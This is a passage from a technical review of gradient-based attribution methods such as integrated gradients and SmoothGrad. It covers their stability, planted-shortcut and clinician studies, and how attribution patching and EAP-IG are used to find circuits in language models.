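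Also in 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the problem to the geometry of the network's function, specifically its curvature, meaning how sharply its contours bend. A contour joins inputs that give the same output, as a contour on a map joins points of the same height, and the gradient points at right angles to it. An attacker who moves an input along a strongly curved contour can therefore change the gradient's direction without changing the output.

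For example, let F be the distance from the point (1, 1), so that its contours are circles around that point. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) lie on the same circle, where the output is 0.01, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second. Moving the input by only 0.014 shifts all the importance from one feature to the other. On a circle with a radius of 1, a move of the same length would turn the gradient by less than one degree.

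IG with the baseline (0, 0) is much more stable in this example. Its scores are (−0.68, −0.72) at the first input and (−0.72, −0.68) at the second. The two lines from the baseline pass through almost the same points, and the slopes differ greatly only near the end. But averaging along a line does not always help, as in the earlier example of near-ties in max(x₁, x₂).

The gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the kinks, where it jumps. Smoothing spreads each jump over a wider region. For example, the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope 1 at x = 0.001 and −1 at x = −0.001. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives about 0.008 and −0.008, so the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.016. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while computing the map has a similar effect. In both cases, the more stable map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

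### Limits on how fast the scores can change

A method is Lipschitz if, for some constant c, moving the input by a distance d never changes a score by more than c × d. If moving the input by d changes each slope of F by at most K × d, the simple gradient is Lipschitz with constant K.

For IG, take two inputs a distance d apart, with the same baseline at a distance of at most D from each. A feature's score is its difference from the baseline times its average slope, and both factors can change:

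- The difference from the baseline changes by at most d. Since the average slope is at most L, this changes the score by at most L × d.
- At position α, the points on the two lines are α × d apart, so the slopes there differ by at most K × α × d. The average of α from 0 to 1 is one half, so the average slope changes by at most Kd/2. Multiplying by the distance D gives a change in the score of at most KDd/2.

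IG is therefore Lipschitz with constant L + KD/2, which agrees with Lundstrom and colleagues' result for functions whose slopes are bounded and change gradually.

ReLU networks have no finite K, because the simple gradient jumps when the input crosses a kink. IG can avoid these jumps. If a network has only one input, its IG score is the change in the output from the baseline, so the score changes no faster than the output. With two or more inputs, the line from the baseline can run along a kink, as in the example with max(x₁, x₂), and there may be no limit on how fast the scores change.

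### Shifting the scale of the pixels

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, compares two equivalent networks whose input pixel values are shifted relative to each other. The networks have the same gradient maps, but whether their IG maps also match depends on the baseline the user chooses.

Suppose the first network computes 2x for a single pixel of brightness x = 0.2. The second network receives z = x − 1 = −0.8 and computes 2(z + 1), so both outputs are 0.4. With a black baseline, which is 0 in the first network and −1 in the second, IG gives 0.4 for both. But if the user sets the baseline to 0 in both networks, it represents white in the second, where IG gives −1.6. IG gives consistent answers as long as the baseline represents the same picture in both networks.

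### Tests on newer networks

Most of these comparisons date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks such as Inception v3 and ResNet-50. The 2026 study by Myana and colleagues included IG and SmoothGrad in tests of six ImageNet classifiers. Three of them (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3) are transformers, a design that became common in image classification after most of the earlier tests. The study did not report results for the unsmoothed simple gradient.

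The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better), the overlap between the map and the marked object (higher is better, up to 1) and the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the picture (lower is better). The last measure uses the worst result from 50 random alterations to each picture.

| Network | Deletion, IG | Deletion, SmoothGrad | Overlap, IG | Overlap, SmoothGrad | Change, IG | Change, SmoothGrad |
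|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 30 | 102 |
| EfficientNet | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.064 | 0.101 | 19 | 17 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.083 | 0.136 | 23 | 24 |
| ViT-Base | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.054 | 0.115 | 21 | 12 |
| EVA-02 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.053 | 0.104 | 134 | 17 |
| DeiT3 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 42 | 40 |

On all six networks, IG did better in the deletion test but SmoothGrad overlapped more with the marked objects, so which method looks better depends on the test. The main deletion results do not show whether either method beats chance, because they include no random ranking and the networks were not retrained.

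Neither method was stable, since a change of 30 means that altering the picture by 1% can alter the map by about 30%. SmoothGrad's maps changed less than IG's on four networks, but far more on ResNet101. Without the adjustment for the size of the scores, SmoothGrad appears 5 to 17 times more stable than IG on every network, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of measure. The test also used random alterations, which are milder than alterations chosen by an attacker.

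### How far methods disagree

Users often have several methods and no test that settles which to trust. Sarpong and Commey report that a study by Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. For example, the simple gradient and IG with a baseline of zero rank the two investments in the ten-year forecast in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Two IG maps can also differ only because they use different baselines.

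The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what a user can infer from the scores of a complete and linear method. Sarpong and Commey write that it makes disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable, but it does not address whether two methods give the same scores. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, for instance, IG and gradient × input always agree.

Agreement between maps is also weak evidence. In a ReLU network without biases, IG and gradient × input give the same logit scores because their formulas are equivalent, so a map from one method would add no independent support for a map from the other.

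## Finding a model's faults: planted shortcuts and studies with people

Even an imperfect attribution method is useful if it helps people discover that a model is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) report two such discoveries made with IG.

One network predicted what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the network used "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A name has no bearing on the type of answer, so the network had presumably learned a coincidence in its training data.

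The other discovery was in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. Several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores, although they were bonded to different atoms. An atom's neighbours should matter, so Sundararajan and colleagues examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically to the prediction.

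The chemistry example is more convincing because the paper traces the identical scores to a cause. For "charles", it reports no further check, such as changing the name to see whether the prediction changed. Neither example shows how often IG reveals a fault. To measure that, researchers plant faults in models and check whether the attributions expose them.

### Planted shortcuts in text

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is likely to fail elsewhere. For example, some film-review classifiers rely mostly on a rating such as "3 out of 10" if the review contains one.

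Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They used invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occur in the original texts:

- Single token: "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
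- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Networks trained on data that included texts with planted shortcuts correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing shortcuts. Networks trained only on the original data got 50% of them right, the same as guessing. The shortcut tokens therefore determined the label, so a faithful method should rank them highest.

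The simple gradient gives one slope for every number in a token's embedding, so the user has to combine these slopes into one score. One way is to take the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For slopes of 3 and −3, the L2 norm is about 4.2, whereas the average is 0.

Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. It is calculated on the top token for single-token shortcuts and on the top two for the others. The table shows the average precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the range in brackets. All methods explain logits. BERT is a transformer from 2018, and the LSTM is an older type of network that processes text token by token.

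| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Simple gradient, average | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| IG, placeholder-token baseline | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |

The L2 norm of the simple gradient was almost perfect on BERT, but IG was better on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. This fits with what Balduzzi and colleagues found, that gradients change less abruptly in residual networks. Averaging the gradients worked poorly on both networks because positive and negative values cancel.

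With a zero baseline, IG had the same precision as gradient × input on BERT in all nine cases, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This is likely because BERT first rescales the embeddings to a standard size. If so, shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The gradients at each point between the baseline and the input are then a multiple of the gradients at the input, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order.

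The methods also disagreed on a film review without a planted shortcut. The L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and IG put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the network associates certain names with a label would not know which method to trust.

Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, and their shortcuts were simple combinations of tokens. Their results support using the L2 norm to look for such shortcuts in BERT, but the reversal on the LSTM shows that this advice may not carry over to other networks.

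### Planted shortcuts in images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of test pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

They then compared its heat maps with an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background. The structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, was 0.62 for the simple gradient and 0.70 for IG. Random noise scored almost zero, so both methods marked the background.

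The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared maps of a mislabelled picture with maps from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was at least 0.73 for every method, so the maps gave little sign that the label was wrong.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

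The table shows the structural similarity for the hospital tag, as a range over the three datasets:

| Maps compared | Simple gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged picture, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.51–0.71 | 0.47–0.79 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged picture, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.42–0.76 | 0.41–0.77 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an untagged picture | 0.32–0.42 | 0.35–0.39 |

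Both methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also seemed to mark it when the network did not. For the dog photographs, the simple gradient's map matched the tag more closely in the sound network (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, since a tag can slightly affect a logit without changing the label. But a user who sees the tag marked could easily conclude that a sound network is faulty. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

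### When the user does not know what to look for

A user who doesn't suspect a hospital tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the maps would not alert such a user. However, by their own scale, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, so the faulty network's maps did differ from the sound network's. It is unclear how much of this difference the fault caused, because the maps of two sound networks may also differ. In any case, a user usually has no sound network for comparison.

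A shortcut that is absent from a picture is especially hard to find with IG. If the shortcut is a white tag and the spot where it would appear is black, IG with a black baseline gives that spot a score of zero, as it did for the black pixels of the blackbird. The simple gradient can still show that brightening the spot would raise the output.

A test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that gradient maps can reveal a planted shortcut, though not reliably. The test used a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with automobiles. It classified 98% of test pictures correctly with the square and 63% without it. The highest point of the gradient map fell on the corner in 96% of the pictures with the square and 56% of those without it. For Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight whole regions, the figures were 100% and 92%. The textbook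 warns that such tools help only if the user knows to check.

High scores in an empty corner are easier to notice across many pictures than in one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within each meaningful region of a picture and collects the averages in a table. In tests, these tables revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the pictures, including some that barely affected accuracy.

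Another approach is to look for the shortcut in the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture could not show the missing patch. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training pictures, and to the pixels that mattered in them, revealed the patch.

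### Asking people to judge a model

A map that marks a fault is only useful if people draw the right conclusion from it. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

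| Model | Simple gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With IG, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the one that relied on the background. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Since everyone saw heat maps, the study does not show how well people would have done without them.

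The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, but not IG, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. A control group saw only predictions. Among participants who did not know that the model might rely on a spurious signal, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad. The maps therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median ratings were the same among participants who had been warned. Only those who had both a warning and a method that tests for concepts named by the user gave a faulty model a median rating as low as 2.

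Some studies measure only whether people like an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether simple-gradient maps gave enough information to understand the decision and made the classification seem trustworthy. Such ratings cannot show whether the maps help people find faults, because a convincing map of a faulty model would also get a high rating.

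### Why a discovery and a failed test can both be true

The 2017 discoveries show that an attribution can lead someone to a fault. The controlled tests measure how often this happens under particular conditions, so poor results in them don't contradict the discoveries.

Suppose a developer looks at 1,000 maps, investigates 20 odd-looking scores and finds that two come from real faults. Those two faults make a good paper, and the developer has lost only some time on the other 18 scores. A tester who can't investigate the same 20 scores and treats them all as faults would be wrong about 18.

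Sundararajan and colleagues could investigate the fault because they knew enough chemistry to expect different scores for the atoms and could examine the network's design. The participants in the user studies had only a few pictures, the predictions and the maps. Some faults are also easier to see in a map than others. A highlighted name is easy to recognise, but a map cannot easily show that a background's blur is the problem.

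Attributions are most useful when a developer uses them to form suspicions about a model and then tests each suspicion on altered inputs. The tests are necessary even when a map looks convincing, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading integrated gradients scores can reliably detect spurious features in every model.

### Doctors who see heat maps

Doctors who use a model have a different task, noticing when an individual prediction is wrong. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) studied this with ten eye doctors and 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The doctors graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale under three conditions: without help, with the network's predicted grades, and with the predicted grades and IG heat maps.

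The table shows the share of cases of moderate or worse disease that the doctors caught (sensitivity) and the share of other cases that they correctly judged to be less severe (specificity):

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heat maps | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the predicted grades. The further gain with heat maps was small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

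Seeing predicted grades with heat maps made the doctors' exact grading more accurate for patients with retinopathy and less accurate for patients without it. According to the trade publication Ophthalmology 360, in *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, accuracy for cases with disease was 48% without help, 50% with predicted grades and 62% with grades and heat maps, while the network alone got 58%. But Sayres and colleagues conclude that, for most cases, adding heat maps was no more effective than showing the grades alone.

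Doctors may have been less accurate on healthy eyes because a heat map has bright spots even when there is no disease, and a doctor could mistake them for signs of damage. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Google's announcement of the study, Sayres and Krause (2018) describe the gains in accuracy but do not mention this loss.

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) studied a screening tool in routine use at a Spanish hospital. The tool recommends whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, and uses IG to mark lesions when it recommends a referral. The study compared 19,828 patients screened before the tool was introduced with 22,962 screened afterwards. Three of the four general practitioners who did the screening became more sensitive to signs of disease.

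However, the practitioners often rejected the tool's recommendations to refer. Their agreement ranged from 23.4% to 86.6%, yet an ophthalmologist judged that 93% of a sample of the rejected cases did need a referral. The marked lesions evidently did not always persuade the practitioners. The study evaluated the whole tool, so it does not show whether the marks contributed to the improvement.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. However, 31% of the changes they made to their decisions because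 of an explanation were for the worse.

Other kinds of explanation may help more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested explanations modeled on a dermatologist's reasoning. Among 76 dermatologists, average accuracy, weighted equally between the two diagnoses, rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. But only 34 improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

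## Attribution inside language models

The classifiers in these medical studies take in pixel values, which can change gradually. A language model takes in tokens, and no token is a tiny step away from "good", so gradient methods compute gradients with respect to the numbers in the tokens' embeddings instead. Researchers also apply these methods to a model's internal parts, and can check a part's score by replacing its output and rerunning the rest of the model.

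### From embeddings to token scores

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token. In GPT-2 Small, each embedding has 768 numbers. The rest of the network is a differentiable function of these numbers, so backpropagation gives a slope for each of them. Gradient × input multiplies each number's slope by the number's difference from its baseline value, and IG does the same with the average slope. Adding up the products for each token's embedding gives one score per token.

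For example, suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1), the baseline is (0, 0) and the average slopes are 0.5 and 0.3. The token's IG score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Adding the products preserves completeness, so the token scores add up to the change in the output. The L2 norm of the slopes worked well for finding planted shortcuts in BERT, but it does not preserve completeness and cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output.

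The usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. In a network that adds up the embeddings, a zero embedding contributes nothing, but in a transformer it is not neutral because the token still occupies a position that the model can attend to. The zero vector is also not normally the embedding of any token, so training does not teach the model to treat it as a missing word. A placeholder token does appear in BERT's training, which may be why it was the better baseline for BERT in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

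Another problem is that the points between the baseline and the input are generally not embeddings the model received in training. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so in training it receives only 50,257 different token embeddings. A half-dark photograph still looks like a photograph, but halving the embedding of "good" gives a vector that matches no word, and the point midway between "good" and "bad" may not mean "mediocre".

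For example, suppose each of two positions can hold one of two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ then give the same output for every possible text. But at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first function and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second. The scores differ because IG uses gradients at embeddings between 0 and 1, which no text can produce. Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both functions, because here they use only real tokens.

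In 2021, Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed discretized integrated gradients, which replace the straight line with a path through points close to the embeddings of real words. The method searches for nearby words between the input and the baseline, then adjusts their embeddings so that no coordinate reverses direction along the path. The slopes are therefore measured closer to inputs the model was trained on. This only partly solves the problem, because even at a real word, a slope describes how the output changes as the embedding moves away from that word. The intermediate words may also not form a sensible sentence.

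### Replacing one activation

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Activation patching measures the effect of a head or MLP by replacing its output, called its activation, with the one it produces on a contrasting prompt.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this kind of replacement throughout their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In one of their tasks, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The contrasting prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Bob", so the text no longer favours Mary over John. A suitable measure m is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The procedure is:

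1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record m.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. Let all later components recompute their activations.
4. Record how far m falls, then repeat step 3 for the next component.

The contrasting prompt acts as a baseline and determines what the result explains. A component that recognises names in general may have the same activation on both prompts, in which case replacing that activation has no effect. The method also requires two prompts that line up token by token, which are easy to write for a sentence about Mary and John but harder to find for free-form text.

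### Attribution patching is gradient × input

Step 3 takes one run of the model per component. Attribution patching estimates all the results from a single backward pass. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. If we treat m as a function of this activation alone, the first-order Taylor approximation around a gives an estimate of how far m falls when we replace the activation:

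m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇m(a)

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the products, so the right-hand side is gradient × input with a′ as the baseline. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) remark in *Matryoshka Attribution* that interpretability researchers rediscovered gradient × input and gave it this new name.

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. To help find one, edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections, or edges. The score for an edge from component u to component v is the change in u's output multiplied by the slope of m with respect to v's input.

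The saving in computation is large because there are many edges. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. It has 32,491 edges if we count each head's three inputs separately and include the model's input and output. By the same count, Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has about 1.6 million.

### Saturated attention

Attribution patching can miss an important component because of saturation. Saturation happens easily in attention heads, which use softmax to divide their attention among the tokens. With two tokens, the first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first token's raw score minus the second's.

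Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the contrasting prompt, and let m be the first token's share. Replacing s moves almost all the attention from one token to the other, but the slope is only about 0.0025 at both ends:

| Method | Effect on m |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | 0.995 |
| Attribution patching, slope at either prompt | 0.030 |
| Second-order estimate at the original prompt | 0.206 |
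| IG with 5 steps | 0.984 |

Attribution patching uses only the slope at one end and finds only 3% of the effect. Five IG steps find almost all of it because some of them fall in the middle region, where the share changes quickly. The second-order estimate also uses the rate at which the slope changes, but that information still comes from one end.

*AtP* (2024) deals with saturated attention by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the later operations. It also describes how components can be missed because their effects cancel. Suppose a component raises m by 5 through one route and lowers it by 4 through another. If the estimate for the second route is −5 instead of −4, the estimated total is 0 and the component appears unimportant. The paper proposes dropping some routes at random during the backward pass, so that the opposing effects do not always cancel.

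*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on finding circuits to edit a model's knowledge, warns that one-step scores often miss key intermediate parts and so produce "broken" circuits.

### Averaging the gradients

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the slope at the original prompt with an average slope for each edge. To compute these averages, EAP-IG runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' input embeddings, mixed in different proportions. Like EAP, it then multiplies each edge's slope by the change in activation between the two prompts.

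The same paper points out a case in which EAP gives every edge a score of zero. Some researchers measure the effect of a replacement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged and positive otherwise. On the original prompt, the divergence is at its minimum, so all its slopes are zero. The blended inputs give non-zero slopes, so researchers can rank edges by KL divergence, which they often use to judge the finished circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also mentions this advantage.

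Another version blends the activations instead of the input embeddings. It has to do this separately for each layer, so the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model. Mueller and colleagues attribute this version to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding circuits made of features instead of heads or neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained for the purpose, re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection, and people find many of these features easier to interpret than neurons.

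Marks and colleagues also use the features to repair classifiers. A person inspects the features a classifier relies on and removes those irrelevant to the task, which helps the classifier generalise better. Unlike with a heat map of a planted shortcut, the user can remove the suspected cause and measure the result.

With N components or edges, L layers and Z steps, the methods need roughly the following numbers of passes for each pair of prompts, apart from the ordinary runs that store the activations:

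| Method | Passes | Edges of GPT-2 Small, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | N forward | 32,491 |
| Attribution patching | 1 backward | 1 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Z forward and backward | 5 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | Z × L forward and backward | 60 |

Activation patching measures a single component's effect exactly in one forward pass, so gradients save computation only when there are many components to score.

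Blending the inputs does not give a true IG score for an internal component, because its activation need not change at a steady rate as the inputs change. For example, suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the component's activation is h = x², and m = h². The slope of m with respect to h is 2x², which averages 2/3, so the method gives a score of 2/3 although m rises by 1. A method called conductance corrects this by multiplying the slope at each step by the change in activation over that step, which gives 1. The correction made little difference in tests by Arora and colleagues, where the average benchmark scores with five steps were 0.82 without it and 0.83 with it.

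### Scores on the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues test circuits on four kinds of task: choosing the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. To test a method, they keep its highest-scoring edges and replace all the others with their activations on the contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit C is

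f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit difference as the full model. They calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out parts working against the correct answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.
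- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and it means that circuits of every size match the full model.

Random circuits have a CPR of about 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of about 0.7. The table compares EAP with EAP-IG using five blended inputs:

| Task and model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
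| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
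| Science (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science (hard), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 cases. The gain was largest for names, where EAP did no better than random on Qwen, and much smaller for the colour questions. On CMD, EAP-IG was better in four cases, level in four and worse in three. Averaging the slopes therefore clearly helps to find the parts that push the model towards the right answer, but is less clearly useful for finding everything that affects the answer in either direction.

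Blending the activations took more computation without a consistent benefit. It had a higher CPR than EAP in seven cases and a lower CPR in four. On the easy science questions for Llama, its CMD was 0.30, compared with 0.11 for each of the other two methods.

### How many steps are enough

Arora and colleagues ran more methods on the same tasks, this time scoring whole attention heads and MLPs. They added a measure called compactness, the share of examples for which the circuit still prefers the original answer to the contrasting one. It averages this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for more than they do in CPR. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of task and model in the validation data:

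| Method | Passes per pair of prompts | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 backward | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 30 backward | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 backward | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| Activation patching | 1 forward per component | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

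Five steps were too few for names on Qwen, where both gradient × input and five-step IG scored 0.25, the same as a random order, while ten-step IG scored 1.37. Going from 10 steps to 30 brought no further gain. For edges, even going from 5 steps to 10 raised the average CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61.

Expected gradients, which takes the gradient at one random point between each pair of prompts, did as well as integrated gradients with a tenth of the passes. The estimate for a single pair is noisy, but the benchmark uses only the average over hundreds of pairs, which cancels much of the noise.

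The one-step results depend on implementation details. Arora and colleagues also list a separate version of attribution patching, with CPRs of 0.77 to 0.95. It beat their gradient × input in eight of ten cases but was worse than 30-step IG in all ten. The fixes proposed in *AtP* changed its CPR by at most 0.03 in the eight cases where Arora and colleagues tested both versions.

On additional tasks with Llama, the benefit of IG depended on the kind of task. For subject-verb agreement, gradient × input had CPRs of 1.10 to 1.26 and IG had 1.10 to 1.27. For addition and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, gradient × input scored 0.14 on every task, slightly below random, while IG scored 0.91 to 1.20. The reason may be that the slopes at the original prompt are representative for grammar but saturated for calculation, although the scores alone do not establish the cause.

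When the researchers scored individual MLP neurons instead of whole components, the two methods had almost the same average CPR, 1.49 for gradient × input and 1.47 for IG. IG was still better at finding small circuits, with an average compactness of 0.60 compared with 0.48. The researchers gave both methods the same total computation, so gradient × input could use up to ten times as many prompt pairs.

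### Learning the scores

Arora and colleagues propose Matryoshka attribution, which learns a score for each component. At each training step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep. It then gives each component a blend of its original and contrasting activations, with more weight on the original for components with higher scores. The weights on the original activations add up to k. The method runs the model with these blends and adjusts the scores so that the model's behaviour changes less.

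The method starts out close to IG. With ordinary gradient descent, the first update is on average proportional to a weighted version of IG, after subtracting the mean over all components. This version multiplies the slope at position t by 6t(1 − t), which is zero at both prompts and highest midway between them. Later updates differ because the blends depend on the scores learned so far. Learning the scores seems to account for the improvement, since a version without learning had an average CPR of 1.33, about the same as IG.

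Matryoshka attribution reached an average CPR of 6.59 on the validation data when scoring edges. Arora and colleagues report that it took first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a CPR this high means that many of the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. The method trains directly on the logit difference that CPR measures, so it can find such circuits without describing how the full model behaves. EAP-IG did better on compactness, with an average of 0.93 compared with 0.83 for Matryoshka attribution.

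Arora and colleagues also point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, because the method is neither complete nor linear. This removes one reason to expect the method to fail, but the evidence that it works comes from the benchmark and concerns which components one can replace while keeping the behaviour.

### Checking scores against interventions

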